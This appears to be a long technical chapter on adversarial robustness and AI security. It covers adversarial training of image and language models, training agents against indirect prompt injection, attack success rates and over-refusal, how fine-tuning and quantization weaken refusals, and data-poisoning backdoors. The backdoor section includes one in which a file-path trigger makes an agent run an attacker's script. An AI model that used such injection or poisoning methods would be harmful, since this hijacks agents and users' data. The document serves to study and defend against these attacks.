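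A certificate also depends on the program that calculates it. Brau and colleagues describe a check of one published certifier that had certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits. Attacks within the supposedly safe distance succeeded on an even larger share. They also warn that a common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, L is too small and the certified distance is too large.

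### Changes outside the perturbation set

Measurements and certificates both apply only to the chosen perturbation set. The certified ℓ2 distance of 1.16 covers changing one of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which the usual ℓ∞ limit forbids. It does not cover changing every number by 8, which the ℓ∞ limit allows, because the ℓ2 distance is then about 1.74.

A model trained for one limit may do much worse under another. Huang and colleagues also tested their best ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. It classified 73.68% of images correctly, compared with 87.28% for the best VanillaBench model in the ℓ2 group. Improving accuracy under one limit can also reduce it under the other. One altered network design raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%, but its ℓ2 accuracy fell from 69.78% to 68.71%.

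The results are worse still when the attacker can choose among several kinds of change. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing, even where average accuracy across the attacks had improved. A developer who reports only the average could therefore miss the most damaging attack.

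Attackers can also make changes that people can see. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter can rotate it, recolor it or cover part of it, as long as people still recognize it. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing hue and saturation alone cut an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

They also tested whether training on visible changes carries over to new ones. They fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet classifier on pictures, half of them covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The copies became better at recognizing pictures under patterns with other shapes, but not under patterns in new colors. Six people who looked at similarly masked pictures classified over 93% of them correctly, even with the heaviest masks.

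## Adversarial training of language models and agents

The limits on pixel changes that define an attack on an image have no equivalent in text. An attacker can darken a pixel by 1 part in 255, but a language model reads text as tokens, which the attacker can only keep or replace. An attacker can use gradients to find promising replacements, but PGD cannot move toward them in small steps as it does with images, so the attacker has to try actual texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

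Counting changed words does not separate permitted changes from forbidden ones either, since adding "not" can change the meaning more than rewording the whole text. An attacker can also write a *jailbreak* (an input meant to make a model break its safety rules) from scratch. Developers therefore cannot define a perturbation set that covers the attacks they expect, so they train on a sample of attacks and hope the model learns to resist others.

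Adversarial training of language models uses the same min-max objective as for images. Developers can generate the attacks in the text itself, in the embeddings the model converts it into, or in the activations passed between the model's layers.

### Attacks written as text

The most direct method searches for a text that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to respond properly to it:

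min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{a ∈ A} −log p_θ(y | x, a) ]

Here x is a request, y is the reply the developer wants (a refusal, for example), a is the attacker's text, and A is the set of texts the search can try. The model gives the desired reply with probability p_θ(y | x, a). If an attack lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the loss rises from 0.69 to 4.6.

Finding attacks to train on takes a lot of computation. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested three automated attack methods on Google's Gemini 2.0. In two tasks, the methods needed between 540 and 125,188 queries to produce their best attack, compared with ten gradient steps for an image. The trainer also has to keep searching, because old attacks stop working as the weights change. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) says that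 the computation required often makes adversarial training impractical for large language models. It also cites a 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that could reduce this computation. The length of added string that a model can resist grows with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the training length should roughly quadruple the length the model can resist.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on text attacks, and the average success rate of three attack methods was about half what it had been against Gemini 2.0.

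### Attacks on embeddings

A model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, uses 3,584 numbers per token. An attack can change these numbers by tiny amounts, so a few gradient steps can replace the search through texts.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, "cat" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and the attack may move an embedding by at most 0.1. The attack could move "cat" to (0.93, 0.07), but no word has that embedding, so nobody could type it. An attacker could type "dog" instead of "cat", but that moves the embedding by 1.41, far over the limit. The model therefore trains on embeddings that no text can produce and misses many word substitutions that an attacker could make.

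This training can still help against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains why for a simplified model that solves regression problems. It derives an upper limit on the model's error under attack, and the limit falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger. The proof does not cover full-sized language models, but the paper also tests an improved version of the method on six of them against six common jailbreaks.

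Researchers were training small language models on altered embeddings by 2019. The method known as CAT, from 2024, applied the idea to safety training. A loss of this kind can be written as

−log p(y | e + δ) + log p(y′ | e + δ) − log p(v | u),

where e is the request's embeddings, δ is the attack, y is a safe reply and y′ a harmful one. The last term covers an ordinary request u and its good answer v, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Suppose that under attack the safe reply has a probability of 0.1 and the harmful one 0.6. The first two terms then add up to 2.30 − 0.51 = 1.79. The second term has no lower limit, so training could go on reducing the harmful reply's probability long after the reply had become very unlikely, and damage the model. CAPO, from the same researchers, instead trains toward a fixed gap between the two replies. A 2025 method, MixAT, adds some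 text attacks to the embedding attacks and takes about as long to run as CAT or CAPO.

None of these methods makes a model robust to all embedding attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) compared several defenses and found that embedding attacks "essentially always succeed" unless the tester restricts them. To tell the defenses apart, the study let attacks change only some of the numbers in each embedding, such as 112 of Gemma's 3,584. The successful unrestricted attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so a tighter distance limit might not have stopped them.

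*Training with Honeypots* (2026) treats embedding attacks as a worst-case test and text attacks as the realistic threat. This is reasonable for a model that people reach only through a website, where they can send nothing but text, but someone who has downloaded the weights can also change the embeddings.

### Latent adversarial training

*Latent adversarial training* makes the change deeper in the network, in the hidden activations, which are the numbers one layer passes to the next. As *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes it, the trainer alternates between attacking and updating the weights, as with images, but adds the change δ to these activations and limits its size to ε. If the change comes after layer l of a network with L layers, the objective is

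min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( f_{l+1→L}( f_{1→l}(x) + δ ), y ) ],

where the L before the bracket is the loss. This is the untargeted form, which steers the model away from the right answer without specifying a wrong one. The targeted form steers it toward a particular harmful answer. Each attack step needs only the layers after l. In a 32-layer model with the change after layer 8, the trainer can run the first eight layers once and repeat only the other 24.

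*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied the untargeted method to models with up to 7 billion weights and tested them on attacks not used in training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) addressed harmful behavior that remains after ordinary safety training. *Same Question, Different Words* used the technique to make a model less sensitive to how a user words a question.

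A variant that needs less compute skips the search. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random noise to selected layers and trains the model to give its original reply despite the noise. Training took only 20 steps on four large GPUs. The researchers then blended the trained model's weights with those of the original to preserve its other abilities. But random changes are much weaker than chosen ones of the same size, as the linear cat classifier showed, so resistance to this noise is poor evidence of resistance to an attacker.

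A limit on the size of changes to hidden activations is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows which texts would produce a given change. A developer who uses this method still has to test the finished model with text.

### Training agents against prompt injection

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page that an AI agent will read. The user is the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. For example, if a user asks for a summary of new emails, one of them might contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The agent receives the user's request and the emails as a single stream of text, and current models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Ordinary safety training offers little protection because forwarding an email is usually harmless.

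Google prepared Gemini 2.5 for such attacks in the following way, according to Shi and colleagues:

1. They generated many conversations in which an agent uses tools such as email or a calendar, and included invented private information.
2. Automated attackers produced thousands of injections that made the model try to leak this information.
3. For each successful injection, they ran the model again with an added warning and kept the replies that carried out the user's request. A second model filtered out any reply that still obeyed the injection.
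4. They fine-tuned the model to give the good replies without the warning. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior rather than showing it replies to copy.

Because the good replies came from the model itself, learning them was less likely to disturb its other behavior.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, which here is a command that sends the attacker a passport number. The table gives the rate for the best injection each method found. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

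| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training worked best against Beam Search, which produces random-looking strings, and worst against TAP, which writes ordinary sentences. The training attacks came from the same three methods, so an unfamiliar method might have succeeded more often. The two models also differ in ways other than this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's.

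OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI keeps generating new attacks against the current agent in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This attacker can test an injection in a simulator, which returns the agent's actions and private reasoning, and revise it before settling on a final version. Outside attackers don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do. OpenAI then retrains the agent, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed.

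One injection OpenAI found this way was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI shipped a retrained agent in December 2025. It gave no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Before running the attacks in the table, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there, because TAP reached a 94.6% success rate once it could search for injections against Gemini 2.5 itself.

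The same pattern had appeared on Gemini 2.0 with eight other defenses, such as filters and added warnings. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defense, an attack developed against the defended model did at least as well as one developed without the defense. In the other eight, the attack developed without the defense did better, possibly because the defense gave the search for attacks a poor signal, as in gradient masking. Careful testing therefore includes both kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues also reported in 2025 that stronger adaptive attacks got past defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

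Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model in September, shows how much the results depend on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding tasks, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker on the same tasks. All the models in the table used extended reasoning. The "probes" in the last column are a separate safeguard that looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads.

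| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 had looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5 against the earlier attacker, but it did slightly worse than Fable 5 against the stronger one. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers rarely know the exact task and risk detection if they try hundreds of times. However, the earlier attacker was at a disadvantage when it produced its low rates, because Gray Swan had trained it against older Claude models and did not adapt it to the ones in the table.

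The results for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a classifier flags a request as a possible cyberattack. In the second test, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, including all those in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so they may have contained the weaker attacks.

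### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so robustness figures mean little without a measure of *over-refusal*, which is how often the model refuses requests it should accept. Anthropic gave several models 61 malicious coding requests and 61 permitted ones, ten times each. Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious requests and helped with 96.9% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. Claude Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious requests as Sonnet 5 but helped with 99.0% of the permitted ones, so models that refuse malicious requests at the same rate can differ in over-refusal.

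The balance between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones also shifts between releases. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security work more often than the other models compared in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), but refused malicious requests less often.

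Classifiers outside the model also produce false alarms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in under 5% of sessions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newer Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally strong. Developers can adjust such classifiers without retraining the model.

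Shi and colleagues dispute the common view that adversarial training always makes a model less capable. They saw no noticeable loss in Gemini 2.5, which scored 1,392 on a public leaderboard, level with other top models. But the leaderboard ranks chatbots by people's votes on their replies, so it probably wouldn't show whether an agent had become too likely to ignore instructions in the documents it reads. Users often want those instructions followed, such as when a document says where to send a form.

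The same problem affects the best result in their paper. When they warned Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP succeeded only 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, so the warning probably accounts for most of the reduction. But it could also stop the agent from sharing information that the user wants shared.

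### Whether a higher attack cost is enough

Neither Google nor OpenAI expects training to stop every injection. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like online fraud, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both argue that a defense is still useful if it makes attacks more expensive. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 at less than $10, low enough that a defense could raise it substantially.

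Making injections more expensive to find helps less when attackers can reuse them more often. Suppose each success is worth $5 and 1% of attempts succeed. An injection sent to 10,000 inboxes earns $500, so raising the cost of finding it from $10 to $1,000 makes the attack unprofitable. Sent to a million inboxes, the same injection earns $50,000 and is still profitable. However, a large campaign is easier to notice, and OpenAI says it can copy attacks seen in the wild and train against them.

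The Gemini results only partly support this argument. Beam Search stopped working on the calendar task, but TAP found its best injection with 2,160 queries on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0. Training slightly lowered TAP's success rate but did not increase the number of queries it needed.

### What a buyer can infer from a published rate

A published attack success rate measures how often a particular attacker succeeded under the stated conditions. A better attacker may succeed more often, so the rate is closer to a lower bound on the danger than an estimate of it.

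Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Some tasks evidently resist repeated attacks much better than others, so a buyer cannot calculate the risk from many attempts using only the rate for one.

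A result of zero successful attacks needs the same caution. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser tasks. By the rule of three, this would put the share of vulnerable tasks below about 2.7%, but only if the 110 tasks were a random sample of what users do. The tasks also used attacks developed against an older model.

Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare, even for a single model. The Decoder gives Opus 5's rate on a Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September report gives 4.8%, measured after Gray Swan added new tasks and attacks. According to VentureBeat, the reports on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 did not show how success grows with repeated attempts, and Google gave only improvements over its earlier models. A buyer can fairly compare models that faced the same attacks in the same test, if it is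 clear which safeguards were on and which model answered.

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever resistance to attack the model learned in training, but not the probes and classifiers that the developer runs on its own servers. Meta offers separate safeguards for people who run open models. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate on a public set of 97 tasks was 17.6% without these safeguards and 1.75% with them.

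## Whether robustness survives fine-tuning and compression

A developer who hardens a model normally tests the version it releases. Users often run a different version, because someone downstream has fine-tuned, quantized or pruned the model, or merged it with others. These steps change the weights, so the developer's robustness figures may no longer apply.

### Fine-tuned image models

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked the robustness of 231 image models during fine-tuning. They adapted one model, pre-trained on 14 million pictures, to six datasets using seven methods. On five of the datasets, they attacked the models with PGD changes of at most 1/255. They ran the attack every 50 steps early in training because the models learned so quickly that testing only after each full pass through the data would have missed these changes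 in robustness.

On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, several methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. On the sixth dataset, which has unfamiliar styles of picture such as sketches, accuracy leveled off instead of falling, so that kind of test would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

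Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss on clean examples, which does not go up when a model becomes easier to attack. Li and colleagues think the models first learn robust features and later add fragile ones, which help predict the class but are easy for an attacker to reverse. For example, a linear classifier might have one strong feature available, with a value of 1 for a cat, and 100 weak ones, each with a value of 0.05. An attacker can move each feature by 0.1. With a weight of 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the others, the margin is 1, and an attack lowers it to 0.9. If fine-tuning raises the other weights to 1, the margin rises to 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6, and the clean loss falls from 0.31 to 0.002. But an attack now lowers the margin by 101 × 0.1 = 10.1, to −4.1, so the classifier gets the cat wrong.

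The researchers compared the methods by plotting the best combinations of accuracy and robustness that each one reached during training and calculating the area under the curve. A larger area means a better balance between the two.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | only the constants added in each layer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
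| Compacter | small added modules, stored compactly | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | small added matrices | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA³ | added scaling factors | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | small added modules | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | only the last layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

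BitFit looks like a safer default than Compacter because it came first or second on all five datasets Li and colleagues tested and never trailed Compacter by more than 0.01. They conclude instead that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter harder ones.

The starting model had no adversarial training, so the study does not show how quickly fine-tuning removes the robustness such training provides. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, describe earlier work in which researchers adversarially pre-trained a model and then replaced only its last layer. The result was much more robust than a model trained from scratch on the new task. Linear probing, which also trains only the last layer, probably did badly in the table because the frozen layers were not robust to begin with.

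Adversarial pre-training is slow. Liu and colleagues cite a small network that takes one hour to train normally and more than 20 hours adversarially. They propose leaving the large model unchanged and placing a small auto-encoder in front of it, which compresses each picture and then rebuilds it. They train the auto-encoder to compress a picture and its attacked copy to nearly the same numbers. Accurate rebuilding alone is not enough, and they construct a case where the rebuilt pictures are almost perfect but the classifier still fails. A fair test of this defense has to attack the auto-encoder and the model together, and the result applies only to that pair.

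### Pruned models

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of compression. One removes whole neurons, and the other replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two narrow ones. Both work best when a few neurons or directions account for most of each layer's output, so developers sometimes train models to have this property.

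Such concentration also helps an attacker. A layer that multiplies changes in each of four independent directions by 1 has an overall size of 2, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared factors. A more compressible layer of the same size might multiply changes in one direction by 2 and changes in the other three by 0. An attacker who changes the input slightly in that one direction gets twice the effect that the same change would have in the first layer.

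Researchers fine-tuned an image model on photographs of house numbers, pushing it harder in each run to rely on fewer neurons. Between the weakest and strongest settings, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.9% to 87.5%, but robust accuracy fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness. The researchers had not yet removed any neurons, so the model's reliance on fewer neurons alone caused this loss. Adversarial training made models more robust overall, but relying on fewer neurons still reduced their robustness by a similar proportion.

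In one experiment, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 was pruned, then fine-tuned to recover its accuracy. After ordinary fine-tuning, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy as more of the network was pruned. The same happened after fine-tuning on attacked images, so a developer who repairs a pruned model with adversarial training still has to retest it.

Pruning can do less damage to robustness if the developer prunes some layers more than others and, during training, discourages a few neurons from dominating. Both changes improved robust accuracy in one study. Other researchers have found that some kinds of sparsity improve robustness, so the effect depends on how and how much a developer prunes.

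### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Language models lose some of their safety training in a similar way. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this happens even when the new training data are harmless. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the figure rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

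Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, using five harmless datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of such requests. LoRA training on 1,600 general instructions raised this to 34–59%, and training that changed every weight raised it to 53.5–84.4%. After training on school mathematics or medical exam questions, the rate was 1.4% or below.

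Still, the type of data does not reliably predict how much safety a model loses. The same mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on these problems, whereas Cao and colleagues found none, so training settings or the safety test must matter too. Even when Cao and colleagues changed only the random seed, compliance typically varied by 5 points across three runs, and by as much as 26.

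*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes the fine-tuning objective as

L(θ) = −E_(x,y)∼D [ log π_θ(y | x) ],

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after request x, and D is the new dataset. If D contains no harmful requests and no refusals, the loss is the same whether or not the model would still refuse a harmful request. Refusals also seem to be easy to disturb. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small part of the weights.

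Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models that refused less, and 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models apparently still carry the information that a request is harmful, but it has less influence on the reply. The study did not establish that this shift causes the lost refusals. It does suggest that a monitor reading activations at the end of the request could keep working after fine-tuning.

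One remedy is to mix refusals into the new training data. In the 2023 study, adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to about 20%, still nearly four times the original rate. *RefusalGuard* instead tries, during training, to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals. It reports much better safety than ordinary LoRA after training on mathematics, with competitive accuracy on the problems. The new model still needs testing with either remedy, particularly since fine-tuning can also weaken resistance to jailbreaks, as *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found with Llama 2 models.

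### Quantized models

Quantization involves no new training, but the conversion program does not measure refusals either. It is designed to keep the stored weights or the model's outputs close to the originals, and developers usually check only whether the quantized model still writes well.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether writing quality can stand in for safety across 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine, writing quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample text to choose how to round. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, a similar method.

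Quantization can also make refusals more common. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at distinguishing harmful requests. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

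Kaya next tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects, and found that the shift depends on the exact rounding errors in a particular file. Shuffling the errors, or replacing them with random noise, shifted behavior in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed compliance roughly in proportion, and reversing their signs changed it in the opposite direction. With the errors at half their real size, Llama-3.2-3B was already 5.8 points less compliant, although a standard check of its predictions showed almost no change.

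Differences between GPTQ files of the same model may help explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often than the original. The two researchers also used different prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

Averages over several models can hide such shifts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that models refused an average of 18.6% of safe prompts at full precision and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another. Neither this study nor Kaya's found a significant change at 8 bits, so 8-bit storage is the safer choice where memory allows.

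An operator can also weaken refusals without changing the model's weights or their digest, by quantizing the KV cache, which some serving engines support. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), DeepSeek-7B refused 51.9% of harmful requests with a full-precision cache, 49.7% with a 4-bit cache and 16.6% with a 2-bit cache.

### Merged models

Someone who merges two models cannot combine their test results into a result for the merged model. Suppose a model has two neurons, the first of which reads feature A and adds its output to the score, while the second reads feature B and subtracts its output. A second model has the same neurons in the opposite order, so it gives the same score as the first for every input. Averaging the two models' weights gives each neuron an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged model's score is 0 for every input.

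People usually merge models that descend from the same base. The neurons in these models are still in matching order, so a failure this complete is unlikely. But good results for both parent models do not guarantee a good result for the merged model.

### One result for one digest

A robustness result applies only to the exact model file tested, identified by its digest, and to the test used. An attestation can record the result as a property claim, in the same signed envelope that publishers use for provenance. The table shows what an attestation of Kaya's jailbreak test on the 4-bit Llama model might contain, with an invented digest.

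| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model digest | 5d0e7a31…, covering the weights, tokenizer and chat template |
| Software and settings | mlx-lm 0.32.2, always choosing the likeliest token, at most 128 tokens per reply |
| Attack | published jailbreak prompts, one attempt each, not adapted to this model |
| Data | 400 held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, with a digest of the list |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
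| Score | complied with 139 of 400 (34.8%) |
| Date | November 2026 |

The original model complied with 180 of the 400 prompts, so its record would give the wrong score for the 4-bit copy. The software settings should include the precision of the KV cache, which the model digest does not cover. The date matters because attacks improve, as they did against Claude Opus 5. An old record may be accurate for its time but far too favorable now.

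A release with a new digest needs either a new test or evidence that the change preserves the old result. For example, if a publisher corrects a typo in the model card, the digest of the whole release changes, but the old result still applies because the signed manifest shows that the weights, tokenizer and template are the same.

For some image classifiers, developers can calculate a certified distance for the quantized copy instead of testing it again. In the earlier example, the Lipschitz-bounded network's winning class leads by 1, and its certified distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If quantization changes each class score by at most 0.1 on any input, the lead shrinks by at most 0.2, and the quantized network's certified distance is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. This calculation requires a proven limit on the change for every input, not only the test images. Standard language models have no useful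 limit of this kind, so their quantized copies need a new test.

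## Backdoors, tested against all three methods

A test shows how a model behaves on the inputs tried. An attacker who plants a backdoor picks a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to contain, and the model behaves normally without it. The four main ways to plant a backdoor are to poison the training data, alter the finished weights, prepare weights that become harmful only when quantized, and rewrite the chat template.

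### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight models. The attack failed when the team used 100 documents.

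Gibberish is easy to learn and notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. Other behaviors need different numbers of poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that about 50 poisoned examples during fine-tuning made open models of up to 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned only to answer "Sure" and then stop. *SilentCall* (2026) taught a model to make a hidden tool call. In 161 training runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but regularly learned it from about 1,000 or more. In both studies, adding clean data gave little protection.

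Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor made a model answer in German when the user's name was Michael. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all of it was poisoned. An auditor who trained a model on a suspicious batch alone could wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless.

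*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands into a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the hidden behavior was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any run produced the command.

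| Model size | Success, file path trigger | Success, rare string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On a set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command, and they scored within a point of a clean model on general benchmarks. But this attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish attack. In the one training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

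Larger models are not always more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to favor one company over a competitor. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while models with at least 709 million weights kept under 15%. Their poison had no trigger, so ordinary training examples could weaken the bias. Clean data is much less likely to correct behavior that appears only with a trigger, which may explain the difference.

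Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an attacker could get text into a training set by posting comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. When they simulated the rest of the process, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore

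0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

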